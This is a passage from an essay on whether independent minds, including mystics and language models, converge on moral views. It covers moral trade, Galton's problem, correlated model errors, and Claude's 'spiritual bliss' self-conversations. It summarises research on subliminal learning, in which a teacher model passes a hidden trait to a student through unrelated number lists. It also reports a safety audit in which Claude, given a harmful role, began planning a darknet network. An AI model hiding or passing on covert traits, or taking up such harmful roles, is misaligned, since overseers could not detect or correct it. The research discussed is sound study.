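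Even if there has been real progress, its causes may not work on the problems that remain. Many oppressed groups won their rights by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do that, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain about how people treat them. I find this the most persuasive of their replies, because it gives a reason to doubt that the trend will continue even if Huemer is right about the history.

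### With and without a moral truth

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is a dilemma. The first possibility is that moral realism is true, meaning that some moral view is correct whatever anyone thinks of it. They expect most people would find the correct view very weird. People might come to believe it and still not want to act on it, just as many of us accept that we should give more to charity but don't want to. If believing it would change their motives, they might prefer not to learn it, just as people avoid lectures about charity. A superintelligent adviser could explain the arguments, but people might understand them no better than a Sumerian priest would understand an explanation of online privacy.

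Wealth would not necessarily make people more willing to act either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return, though one might expect the very rich to run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest on others. And someone who wants to collect galaxies for the sake of owning them will always want more.

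This side of the dilemma is more convincing about humans than about other minds. The moral truth would seem alien to us partly because of our attachments to our partners, families and species. A mind without those attachments might find it natural, although it could have other attachments that made the truth seem alien to it too.

Now suppose moral realism is false, and what is good depends on what each of us would want after ideal reflection. People would then be more likely to care about what is good but have less reason to agree about it, because ethics has many free parameters, questions about value that consistency and factual knowledge leave open. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to decide exactly what pleasure is and which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has ever had. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Parfit's remark that the pleasures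 of quenching a great thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. With more facts, the two utilitarians would know what causes each experience, but not how to rank them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare expecting shared human preferences to settle the matter to expecting two people to pick the same needle from an astronomical haystack.

A believer might answer that every mind is drawn to some states and repelled by others, and that the first are good and the second bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people value hard exercise and sad films, which can be unpleasant. Their reply is fair for many experiences but weaker for agony, which hardly anyone values for its own sake. Minds might therefore agree about the worst experiences long before they agree about the best. They could still disagree, as Pearce and classical utilitarians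 do, about whether happiness can make up for agony, which is another free parameter. But advanced minds would need much less agreement to refrain from torture than WAM-convergence requires.

### Different ways to reflect

Joe Carlsmith, whose 2021 essay on idealised values Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, thinks the idea of ideal reflection also has a problem. If a paperclip-maximising robot had its goal written in one part of its program, its engineers could make it more knowledgeable and then check that the goal was still the same. But human values are a jumble of feelings, beliefs and habits that reflection is supposed to make coherent, and we have no separate record of our true values to check the result against.

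Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Its favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which it describes as "kind of like happiness", though probably not conscious. Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies. His enlarged self may see something precious that he can't, or it may have become an alien that happens to descend from him. He looks for a way to tell which procedures for idealising a person are right, but finds problems with every option he considers.

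The procedure people choose for reflecting on their values could decide which values they end up with. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or logical errors, but turns altruists who read it into egoists. If two altruists with identical values reflect on them, and only one reads the novel, they may end up with opposite values. The philosopher Alex Horne concludes that our actual self is completely free to choose which ideal self to give authority to. If he is right, two people could start with the same values, reason without error, and still disagree.

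Katz's view of yoga raises the worry that a process which seems to remove distortions may be adding something of its own. Carlsmith does not draw the comparison, but his problem is similar and goes further, because even a mind that could put aside all its old habits would have to decide which values to adopt next.

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo et al., 2025) rejects the assumption that rational agents will converge. Leibo and colleagues argue that people disagree partly because they make mistakes, but also because they have different interests, histories, ways of life and positions in society. They therefore compare progress to sewing a patchwork quilt, meaning that groups work out rules for living together while they go on disagreeing. Their evidence is that deep disagreements have persisted throughout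 history despite intellectual progress. This evidence is limited, because people can also keep disagreeing when a question has an answer that is hard to find, as they did for thousands of years about what the stars were. But working out such rules is good advice either way, since groups have to live together long before they settle these questions.

### Moral trade

Moorhouse and MacAskill think shared human preferences are too weak to make even humans agree on the details of their values. Such agreement would have to come from something about the world itself, such as much better arguments for one moral view, or a goodness in some experiences that anyone who has them can recognise. But that would also affect aliens and AI systems. They therefore think convergence among humans alone is less likely than convergence among almost nobody or among very different beings. They recommend acting mainly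 on the assumption that very different beings will converge, chiefly because our actions would then do more good. This may be a sensible reason to act on the assumption, but it is not evidence that the assumption is true.

Believers can also reply that a good future may not require agreement. The philosopher Toby Ord describes moral trade, in which people with different values make deals that each thinks will improve the world. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie not littering. In a summary of the 2025 essay, Will MacAskill imagines environmentalists looking after the Earth while utilitarians spread joy through distant galaxies. Superintelligent advisers could find such deals easily and make the contracts impossible to break. Even a small minority with the correct moral view might then get most of what it wanted.

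Trade works best between groups that want different things. Suppose two groups each own half the Earth and half the distant galaxies. If one group cares only about the Earth and the other only about the galaxies, they can swap and each get everything they want. But if both groups value every region equally and want to do incompatible things with it, neither gains from a swap. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that two people who both care about worship, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Sometimes one project can satisfy both sides. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create beings that have both.

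A group could also make threats, for example to mistreat animals unless people who care about animals pay it not to. Suppose that groups spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out such threats and the other 99 per cent on good things. If bad things count as much as good ones, the total value is 99 − 1, or 98 per cent of what it could have been. If bad things count a hundred times as much, the total is 99 − 100, and the future is worse than nothing. Trade and other forms of cooperation also offer little protection against a mind strong enough to take what it wants.

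MacAskill nevertheless thinks that the possibility of trade is a good reason for optimism. He used to believe that the future, if humanity survives, would on average be less than 1 per cent as good as it could be, and he now puts the figure at 5 to 10 per cent. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says that some more hopeful views are "not totally doomed". For instance, people whose values other groups can satisfy using few resources may reasonably expect a great future, even if no one else shares those values. If they got what they wanted through trade, an outside observer might easily mistake the result for convergence.

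## Whether the minds that agree are independent

An observer could also mistake copying for convergence. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a paper in which he counted how often pairs of marriage customs occurred together among several hundred peoples. He found, for instance, that peoples whose custom was for a husband to move in with his wife's family were also more likely than chance would explain to have the husband and his in-laws deliberately ignore each other. Tylor inferred that the two customs were causally connected. Francis Galton, who heard the paper, asked how many of these peoples were independent. If several of them had inherited or borrowed both customs from a single source, Tylor had counted one case several times.

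Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. George Murdock tried to reduce it by sorting about 1,200 peoples into roughly 200 groups of close relatives and neighbours. He and Douglas White then picked representatives of these groups, which gave them a sample of 186. This smaller sample was better evidence because many of the peoples they left out would only have duplicated their neighbours. Even these 186 are probably not all independent, since trade, conquest and missionaries have connected distant societies as well.

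### Ten witnesses or one

Suppose ten minds all accept some moral principle. Each had a 90 per cent chance of accepting it if the convergence claim is true, and a 50 per cent chance if the rival claim is true. One mind's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. The ratios of independent agreements multiply, so the combined ratio for all ten depends on how many of the minds reached the principle separately. The last column below assumes that the convergence claim had a 10 per cent chance of being true before the agreement was taken into account.

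| Where the ten agreements came from | Likelihood ratio | Probability of convergence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent minds | 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357 | 98 per cent |
| Three lineages, with copying inside each | 1.8³ ≈ 5.8 | 39 per cent |
| Ten copies of one source | 1.8 | 17 per cent |

In practice we rarely know whether minds are independent, and even a small doubt greatly weakens the evidence from their agreement. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten took their answer from one source, and a 90 per cent chance that each reached it alone. If the convergence claim is true, the probability that all ten agree is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.40. If the rival is true, the probability is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.051. The likelihood ratio is then about 8, compared with 357 if the minds are known to be independent. Even a 1 per cent chance of a common source reduces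 it to about 59.

The ratio falls so far because, under the rival hypothesis, ten independent minds would all accept the principle only once in 1,024 times, so if they do all accept it, a common source is a much more likely explanation than chance. Adding more minds doesn't help. With fifty unanimous minds and the same 10 per cent doubt, the ratio is only about 1.9, because fifty independent minds would rarely be unanimous even if the convergence claim were true.

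A common source can be right. Ten pupils who learn Pythagoras's theorem from the same textbook have one source, but if each works through the proof, they have also checked it ten times. Mystics often say they have checked their tradition's teachings in this way, by experiencing what the teachings describe. If Katz is right that the teachings shape the experience, this check is much weaker, because the experience depends on the teachings it is meant to test.

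### Borrowing among mystics

Stace's reports come from five religions and from people with none. The number of independent witnesses among them depends on who had read whom.

Plotinus, who taught philosophy in Rome in the third century, held that everything comes from the One, which is beyond thought and description, and that the soul can return to it by letting go of everything else. His philosophy, Neoplatonism, reached Christian mystics largely through an author of about the year 500 who pretended to be Dionysius, an Athenian converted by St Paul. The false name gave his books great authority, and scholars did not show how much he owed to Proclus, a later Neoplatonist, until 1895. Eckhart and Ruysbroeck both drew on this tradition.

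When a Christian, a Kabbalist and a Sufi all write about a nameless One, they may be closer to one witness than to three, because Neoplatonism reached all three traditions. Muslim readers met Plotinus in the ninth century, in an Arabic paraphrase that circulated as the *Theology of Aristotle*. In eleventh-century Spain the Jewish poet Solomon ibn Gabirol wrote a Neoplatonic book in Arabic, and by the thirteenth century Neoplatonic ideas were helping to shape the Kabbalah. Christian scholars knew Ibn Gabirol by a Latin version of his name, and some took him for a Muslim. The Christian mystic Eckhart quoted both the Jewish philosopher Maimonides and the Muslim philosopher Avicenna, who had written notes on the *Theology*.

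Not everything in these traditions comes from Plotinus. Some Sufis spoke of identity with God at about the time the paraphrase appeared, and al-Hallaj, whose execution makes his testimony more valuable, probably owed little to the paraphrase. But al-Hallaj had travelled in India, and Zaehner argued that an earlier Sufi, Abu Yazid al-Bistami, had learned Hindu doctrine from a teacher from Sind. The Sufism scholar A. J. Arberry disagreed. It would be very hard to prove that a ninth-century mystic never met anyone who knew Hindu ideas, and even a small chance of contact matters a great deal, as the calculation above shows.

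Stace's best pair, Eckhart and the Upanishads, is more likely to be independent. The possible link between them is Plotinus, who joined a Roman campaign against Persia hoping to learn about Persian and Indian philosophy, but the emperor was killed and Plotinus fled to Antioch. Most scholars think that Greek sources are enough to explain his ideas. If they are right, Eckhart and the Upanishads count as two independent witnesses, which would give a ratio of about 3.2 with the numbers above. Buddhism is harder to count as a third, because it began in India among people who were already debating similar ideas.

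Whether witnesses are independent also depends on the claim being tested. Eckhart and the Upanishads are good separate evidence of what human minds tend to report, but they are not independent evidence about all advanced minds, because all humans share one lineage.

Borrowing became much easier in the nineteenth century. Robert Sharf, a scholar of Buddhism, argued in the 1990s that the modern picture of Buddhism as a path to a special inner experience owes a great deal to the West. Asian reformers wanted to defend their religions against missionaries and colonial critics who dismissed them as superstition. A Buddhism based on direct experience looked more like a science and was harder for outsiders to refute.

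In Japan, the philosopher Kitaro Nishida took up William James's idea of "pure experience". His friend D. T. Suzuki, who had worked for eleven years with a publisher in Illinois, put experience at the centre of the Zen he explained to Western readers. The close agreement those readers could then find between Zen and James may have come partly from James's own influence.

James had Asian sources too. In the Gifford Lectures, he quotes Swami Vivekananda, a Hindu monk with a Western-style education who became famous in America after speaking at the Parliament of Religions in Chicago in 1893. Decades later, Huxley studied in California with a swami from Vivekananda's order. James, Suzuki and Huxley came from different countries and wrote about different religions, but their accounts were not independent.

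Sharf's argument is strongest as an account of how modern Buddhists describe such experiences and why they value them. It doesn't show that nobody had the experiences earlier. Janet Gyatso, a scholar of Tibetan Buddhism, points out that Tibetan writers discussed their own meditative experiences long before this exchange with the West. Their testimony is therefore better evidence for the common core thesis than that of a modern meditator who has read Suzuki.

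### Anthologies

An anthology can make even independent traditions look more alike than they are. Suppose each of ten religions has produced 10,000 pages of writing, and one page in 200 speaks of the unity of all things. An editor could collect 50 such pages from each religion into a 500-page book without misquoting anyone. Readers would see ten traditions in complete agreement, but not the other 99,500 pages. The editor could produce much the same book whether unity was the central teaching of all ten religions or a minor theme in each, so the book is almost no evidence for either.

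Huxley's *The Perennial Philosophy* has this problem. He named its first chapter "That Art Thou", after a line in the Upanishads, and included passages by Eckhart and other Christians. Readers therefore encounter Eckhart as a commentator on a Hindu doctrine, and learn much less about what he preached on the Trinity. The passages are real, and Huxley never claimed to have chosen them at random, but his selection can't show how common such passages are. To find that out, a researcher would have to choose which pages to read before knowing what they said, and also report the pages that disagreed.

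### Language models as witnesses

Companies on several continents now build language models, but if all their models accepted the same moral principle, that would probably be weaker evidence for it than agreement among as many independent minds. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) surveyed the beliefs expressed by eight models from six companies, and they warn that the models are "not independent draws". The models learned from overlapping text, some may have learned from one another, and they went through broadly similar post-training, the stage that turns a predictor of text into an assistant.

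Post-training may produce some agreement that the text alone would not. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after this stage. Its answers about whether the world is good and safe were within the human range before post-training. Afterwards they were bleaker and close to those of the other companies' models. The study compared only one pair of models, so it can't show which part of the training was responsible or whether other models change in the same way.

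Developers also train new models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation, and they do not always disclose it. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that in July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Experts raised doubts about the allegation, but if it is true, a moral view that both models hold may come from a single source, even though different companies built them.

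Correct answers are weak evidence of whether models are independent. Two good pupils working separately will both write that 7 times 8 is 56, but if both write 53, their teacher will wonder whether one copied from the other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another.

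On the first leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 13 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 60 per cent and 33 per cent. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

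Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, tended to share more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company, design and size where they had the data. Huh and colleagues found that more capable models represent the world in more similar ways. But if better models also share more errors, their growing agreement is not enough to show that they are converging on the truth.

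Independent minds can make the same mistake. People who write multiple-choice tests try to make the wrong answers tempting, so agreement on wrong answers above the level of random choice is weak evidence of a shared source. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, often because one option was attractive but wrong. A majority vote among fifteen models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. Yet for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. Anyone who polled advanced minds to find moral truths would face the same difficulty, and would have no answer key to reveal it.

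If ethics has many free parameters, questions with no single right answer are a closer match for values. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 such requests, based on what real users had asked, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They reported 25 of the models in detail. To compare two answers, they turned each into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models in the Qwen family produced the same nine words. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or training on other models' outputs might explain the similarity, but they could not check because companies keep the details of training secret.

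Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* that this evidence is weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20 to 32 per cent of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Some of the apparent agreement therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it, because the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

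Neither team measured how similar people's answers would be to one another. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that did, on creative tasks, and found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did. This makes it more likely that the models' similarity isn't due only to the requests.

The best-known result in *Artificial Hivemind* is that models asked for a metaphor about time mostly called it a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues tried twelve topics and found that time was among those with the least varied answers, so it was a favourable topic for finding agreement. In their test, about 80 per cent of the answers about time included a river. Marcus Aurelius compared time to a river in the second century, and many writers have done so since. Agreement among models that learned from those writers is not new evidence that time is more like a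 river than a glacier, which was also among the answers.

Reading a model's training data may not be enough to tell where its traits came from. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it generate material that never mentioned the trait, such as lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on that material. In one experiment with number lists, the student, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent afterwards. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues reliably found such effects in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also found them in a smaller Qwen model.

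The student usually picked up the trait only if it had started from the same underlying model as the teacher. Such transfer therefore poorly explains agreement between unrelated families of models, but it makes models within a family even less independent than their training data alone would make them. The effect may also be less general than it first seemed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method of adjusting a model by training a small set of added numbers. OpenAI does not disclose how it adjusts its models for customers, so this explanation is hard to check on the GPT models.

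### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on the model's testing, is relevant to both the dispute over mystics and the dispute over advanced minds. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them very little instruction beyond saying they were free to do as they liked. The copies usually began by discussing consciousness or their own existence, then thanked each other profusely, and then wrote about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis and blank space to represent silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had emerged "without intentional training for such behaviors".

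The researchers counted words and emojis in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. The symbol for the sacred syllable *om* appeared in 32 per cent of them. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

The copies discussed consciousness or their own nature in 90 to 100 per cent of conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) applies the 90 per cent figure to the whole progression into bliss, but Anthropic says only that "most" of the conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity by the thirtieth turn.

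Claude sometimes reached this state even when it had a task. In automated safety tests, some of which gave it a harmful role, it did so within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of conversations. In one of these conversations, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. Claude began with plans for a darknet network and ended with the characters for "one", "nothing" and "emptiness", a reference to a "gateless gate", and a title of the Buddha.

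These conversations have several features on Stace's lists, including unity, joy and a sense of the holy. One copy wrote that "all words dissolve into the pure recognition they always pointed toward", which is close to ineffability. Someone who accepts both the common core thesis and the convergence claim might welcome Claude as new evidence, on the grounds that a mind with no body or childhood had found what the mystics found.

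But Claude was trained on the mystics' writing, or at least on a great deal of writing about them. "The Gateless Gate" is the usual English title of a thirteenth-century Chinese collection of Zen stories. Anthropic also reports that Claude almost never mentioned supernatural beings, and drew on Buddhism and other Eastern traditions for spiritual ideas that were not religious. This sounds more like the modern, experience-centred spirituality that Sharf describes than like the religion of a medieval monastery. The vocabulary suggests, though it does not prove, that Claude's spiritual ideas come from the same tradition as those of Suzuki's and Huxley's readers. In any case, all 200 conversations were between copies of one model, so they don't show that independent minds agree.

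### Later models and other companies' models

If advanced minds ended up in spiritual bliss, more advanced models should reach it at least as often as less advanced ones. Anthropic ran a similar test for its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, with 200 conversations for each of several Claude models. The bliss ending appeared in 32 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Claude Opus 4.6 ended 57 per cent of its conversations by exchanging single emojis. In 55 per cent of Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies stayed coherent but kept discussing why they could not end the conversation.

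Lopez-Sola and colleagues got a different result. They connected copies of seven models from six companies, and four settled into bliss: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found no bliss in Claude Sonnet 4.5's generation. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stayed in the earlier stages.

The two teams may have counted different things. Anthropic describes bliss as long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emojis. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself sort the conversations into six phases and counted the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", as bliss. Their definition seems broader, and some of the emoji exchanges that Anthropic put in a separate category might have met it. Their instructions were also more suggestive. They told each copy that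 it could explore any direction "that calls to you", while Anthropic used variations on a plainer sentence about acting freely.

The four models come from four companies, which is some evidence that the cause is not specific to Anthropic. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from the dynamics of dialogue rather than any particular model. Those dynamics can't be the whole explanation, because the three models that did not reach bliss were also talking to copies of themselves under the same instructions.

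Ko and Geiping found more variety in a different setting. They had models debate 20 controversial topics with copies of themselves for 20 turns, then compared the meanings of the final replies. The conversations started out similar but moved apart, and each model's final replies were closer in meaning to one another than to those of any other model. This remained true when the copies had no side to defend. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes two copies of GPT-5.2 that were free to discuss anything and also settled into a stable ending, but they were revising a template for a "Growth Contract" rather than writing anything that resembled a mystical text.

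### Rival explanations for the bliss

Feedback is one possible cause. In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Alexander (2025) suggests that Claude has only a slight leaning towards spiritual talk, which grows because each copy builds on what the other has just written. If each message were 5 per cent more spiritual than the last, the sixtieth reply would be about 19 times as spiritual as the opening message. A person talking to Claude would normally interrupt this by changing the subject.

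This explains how a leaning could become so strong, but not why it was spiritual. Training is the obvious place to look. Even before Opus 4, *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) reported that "modest coaxing" could lead conversations with Claude towards religious themes. Models learn from text that includes much mystical writing and many stories about machines that become conscious. Post-training then rewards them for being warm and agreeable. Ko and Geiping discuss the related suggestion that without a human partner, a model falls back on whatever character its training reinforced most.

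The changes between Claude models also point to training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that this model showed fewer spiritual behaviours and expressed less emotion than its predecessors. The company had been trying to reduce some kinds of flattery, and says part of the drop in expressiveness was accidental. If a developer can remove much of a behaviour partly by accident, it is unlikely that every capable mind is bound to discover it.

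The test may also have contributed, because the copies usually had to keep talking. When Anthropic let them end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the bliss. Two polite people who couldn't end a conversation might also end up thanking each other in fewer and fewer words. Being unable to leave explains the gratitude and the silence better than it explains the Sanskrit, so training is probably part of the explanation too.

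Claude might instead have been seeking a state it valued. When Anthropic showed it the transcripts, Claude described them as positive and joyous, on the assumption that it had experiences at all. But it could describe a conversation as joyful after reading it without having steered towards joy during it. When Claude had the choice to stop, it did so after seven turns, which is also some evidence that it was not seeking the bliss.

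The bliss might still matter for the convergence claim if it came with better values. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that models refused or safely answered more of the dangerous requests after talking to a copy of themselves, and that the improvement was larger after conversations that ended in bliss. But the conversations with and without bliss came mostly from different models, and DeepSeek's model also became safer after a conversation about arithmetic. The conversations also moved the models' stated beliefs towards moral relativism, whether or not they ended in bliss, which fits poorly with the idea that the models had glimpsed a moral truth that every advanced mind will come to share.

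A defender could reply that Claude did find the mystics' insight and that Anthropic then trained later models not to express it. Stace said something similar about Henry Suso and the Church, although nobody appears to have compared the two cases. The reply is possible, but training would then explain both why the earlier model expressed the insight and why later models don't, so the later models' outputs would be as uninformative as the earlier model's.

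## Whether the question or the instrument produces the agreement

Minds that have never influenced one another can still appear to agree because of how someone questions them. Suppose a waiter asks every table whether the food was all right, and everyone says yes. The diners haven't copied one another, and they may have eaten different meals and enjoyed them to different degrees, but the question left them little else to say. This is shared framing, meaning agreement that comes from the question, the categories, the translation or the measuring instrument. Researchers can create it by using descriptions so loose that everyone fits them, by sorting one culture's experiences into another's categories, or by letting people know what they are expected to report.

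### Descriptions that fit everyone

Suppose two artificial agents, when asked about their values, both endorse "less suffering, more flourishing". Each then receives 100 units of resources. The first spends 90 on preventing suffering and 10 on flourishing, and the second does the opposite. Someone who had read only their statements would conclude that their values had converged, yet each agent would think the other had misallocated 80 units.

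Two agents can sincerely endorse a slogan about reducing suffering and increasing flourishing and still have different priorities. The slogan settles what to do when an action does both, but not when one has to be given up for the other. Nearly any agent with some concern for others would endorse it, so their agreement on it is very weak evidence that they share priorities. Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. If 95 questions out of 100 involve no such sacrifice, the two agents may agree 95 per cent of the time, and that figure mostly reflects the choice of questions.

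William James similarly wrote that the mystical feeling of enlargement and union has "no specific intellectual content" and can ally itself with very different philosophies. Hood (2008), in *Theoretische Konzepte aus der empirischen Mystikforschung*, replies that this is not a problem for defenders of the common core thesis, since they already accept that the experience is ineffable and that culture affects how people interpret it. That is a good defence of a shared experience, but it does not help a perennialist such as Huxley, who wanted mystics to agree about what is real and what to live for.

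A definition can also remove disagreement before anyone looks for it. Stace excluded visions and voices from mystical experience because, as Love of All Wisdom explains, he knew that nobody has a vision of Jesus without having heard of Jesus. He was entitled to do so, but this removed the experiences with the most obvious cultural content. The rest were bound to look more alike, so any agreement among them tells us little about religious experience in general.

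### Categories from one tradition

Cross-cultural psychologists distinguish an "imposed etic", a category that researchers take from one culture and apply to another, from a "derived etic", which makes sense to people in each of the cultures. Mosurinjohn, Roseman and Girn (2023), in *Psychedelic-induced mystical experiences*, argue that "religion" itself began as an imposed etic. European colonisers treated whatever looked like Christianity as a people's religion, and ignored or persecuted much of the rest. A scholar who later compared those "religions" would find that they all resembled Christianity, partly because the colonisers had selected them for that resemblance.

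Mosurinjohn and colleagues make a similar complaint about "mysticism" in research on psychedelic drugs, where researchers treat mystical experiences as positive by definition. Drug users also describe visits to hell, meetings with malevolent beings, and the feeling of fusing with a meaningless universe. These experiences don't count as mystical, so researchers who survey mystical experiences will find them joyful everywhere.

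Even the word "nature" can be hard to translate. The anthropologist Colin Scott reports that the Cree language has no equivalent. Its word for life covers human and animal "persons", and the Cree also attribute qualities of personhood to spirits and some features of the landscape. Suppose a researcher asks a Cree hunter and a Californian software engineer whether they have ever felt at one with everything around them, and both say yes. The researcher would record the same answer for both, even though the engineer may be describing a single, very unusual experience and the hunter may be describing how the world normally is.

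Taves, Ihm and colleagues (2023), in *The Inventory of Nonordinary Experiences (INOE)*, tested one such translation. They asked Americans what "religious" meant, and asked Hindi-speaking Indians about *dharmik*, the usual Hindi equivalent. About 43 per cent of the American answers mentioned belief, compared with 17 per cent of the Indian ones. The Indians more often connected *dharmik* with morality and norms, though the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker. So if equal numbers in the two countries called an experience religious, they might mean different things by it. The words for "spiritual" matched much better, so researchers can't assume in advance whether a translation distorts the answers.

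Surveys of moral values face the same risk, though Taves and colleagues do not discuss them. If one language's nearest word for "justice" suggests obeying the law, and another's suggests dividing things equally, speakers of both languages could rank justice first while disagreeing about whether to obey a law that divides things unequally.

### Testing Stace with Stace's own list

Hood took the statements in his Mysticism Scale from Stace's list of features, so critics call the scale a circular test of Stace's claims. Taves (2020), in *Mystical and Other Alterations in Sense of Self*, argues that Hood built Stace's assumptions into the scale, including the assumptions that the experience of unity is positive and that culture plays no significant part in forming it.

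But a questionnaire can count against the theory it came from. A doctor who thinks that a certain fever always comes with a rash can ask patients about both, and may find that many have only one. Something similar happened in Hood's first analysis, in 1975. Stace had said that the experience of unity always brings bliss, and that the bliss is part of the experience. Hood found that statements about unity formed one factor, which he described as an intense experience that people need not interpret positively. Joy, sacredness and the sense of having learned something belonged mostly to a second factor.

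Hood still regards joy as integral to the common core, although "on the fringe so to speak". Taves thinks Hood's own results favour separating joy from unity. She is right that they give little support to Stace's claim that joy "always" accompanies unity, but people can score high on two separate factors, so the results don't show that joy and unity usually occur separately.

The scale is much worse at finding what Stace left out, because statistical analysis can't detect experiences that the questionnaire doesn't ask about. Taves cites a 2006 study at Johns Hopkins University in which volunteers took psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, then filled in a questionnaire based on Stace's features and a broader one about altered states. On the broader one, they averaged 8.00 for pleasant feelings of unity, 8.87 for visionary effects and 5.03 for dread at losing the self. These scores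 come from sets of questions of different lengths, so we can't rank them exactly. Still, someone who saw only the answers to the first questionnaire would know about the unity but very little about the visions or the dread.

Researchers can also influence the result by choosing whom to ask. To check the Mystical Experience Questionnaire, which psychedelic researchers often use, one team recruited people who had had "a profound experience with psilocybin mushrooms" through websites for people interested in spirituality. A later check used volunteers whom researchers had screened for mental illness and given the drug in surroundings meant to make the experience pleasant. In both groups, unity went together with good feelings. This link may hold for such people in such surroundings, but it can't show that unity is pleasant in itself.

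The Mystical Experience Questionnaire and Hood's scale both come from Stace, yet people's answers to them group differently. Statements about sacredness and insight group with joy on Hood's scale but with unity on the Mystical Experience Questionnaire. Losing track of space and time groups with inner unity on Hood's scale but forms a separate factor on the questionnaire. If the structure of the experience alone determined how the answers grouped, the groupings should match. Taves says the difference might come from the wording, respondents' understanding of it, or their experiences, and that it is hard to tell which without questions that researchers have checked one by one.

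New questionnaires don't always provide independent evidence either. One scale based on Buddhist teachings has 13 statements about awareness without a division between self and world. Its designers took ten of them from earlier questionnaires, including Hood's, and asked only about pleasant forms of the state. If its results match those from Hood's scale, that will be partly because the two share statements. Another questionnaire measures "ego dissolution", a more secular term, though it has cultural associations of its own. When Matthew Nour and colleagues gave it to 691 people, those who reported more loss of self also tended to report more mystical unity. The two kinds of questionnaire may therefore be measuring much the same state under different names.

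Hood's reply is that he does not depend on questionnaires alone. He points to three kinds of evidence that reach the same conclusion by different methods:

- In factor studies, inner unity appears as a distinct factor in both the United States and Iran.
- Mystics who compare notes recognise each other's experiences. Forman, who has practised a form of meditation derived from Advaita since 1969, found that a Zen abbot and a novice in Siddha Yoga described the same pure consciousness event as his own.
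- Scholars working separately have found common ground in the texts of Advaita, Madhyamaka Buddhism and, in one case, Christianity.

This is a good reply to the charge of circularity, because a flaw in Hood's scale would not affect a conversation between two meditators. But conversations and texts have their own framing problems. Two people comparing an experience that both consider beyond words have few ways to discover that their experiences differ. Scholars who had not cited one another may still have learned what to look for from James or Stace. Komarovski, a specialist in the Madhyamaka texts, denies that the realisation they describe is a pure consciousness event. Hood is right that agreement between methods deserves weight, but how much depends on whether the same expectation guided all three.

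### The Inventory of Nonordinary Experiences

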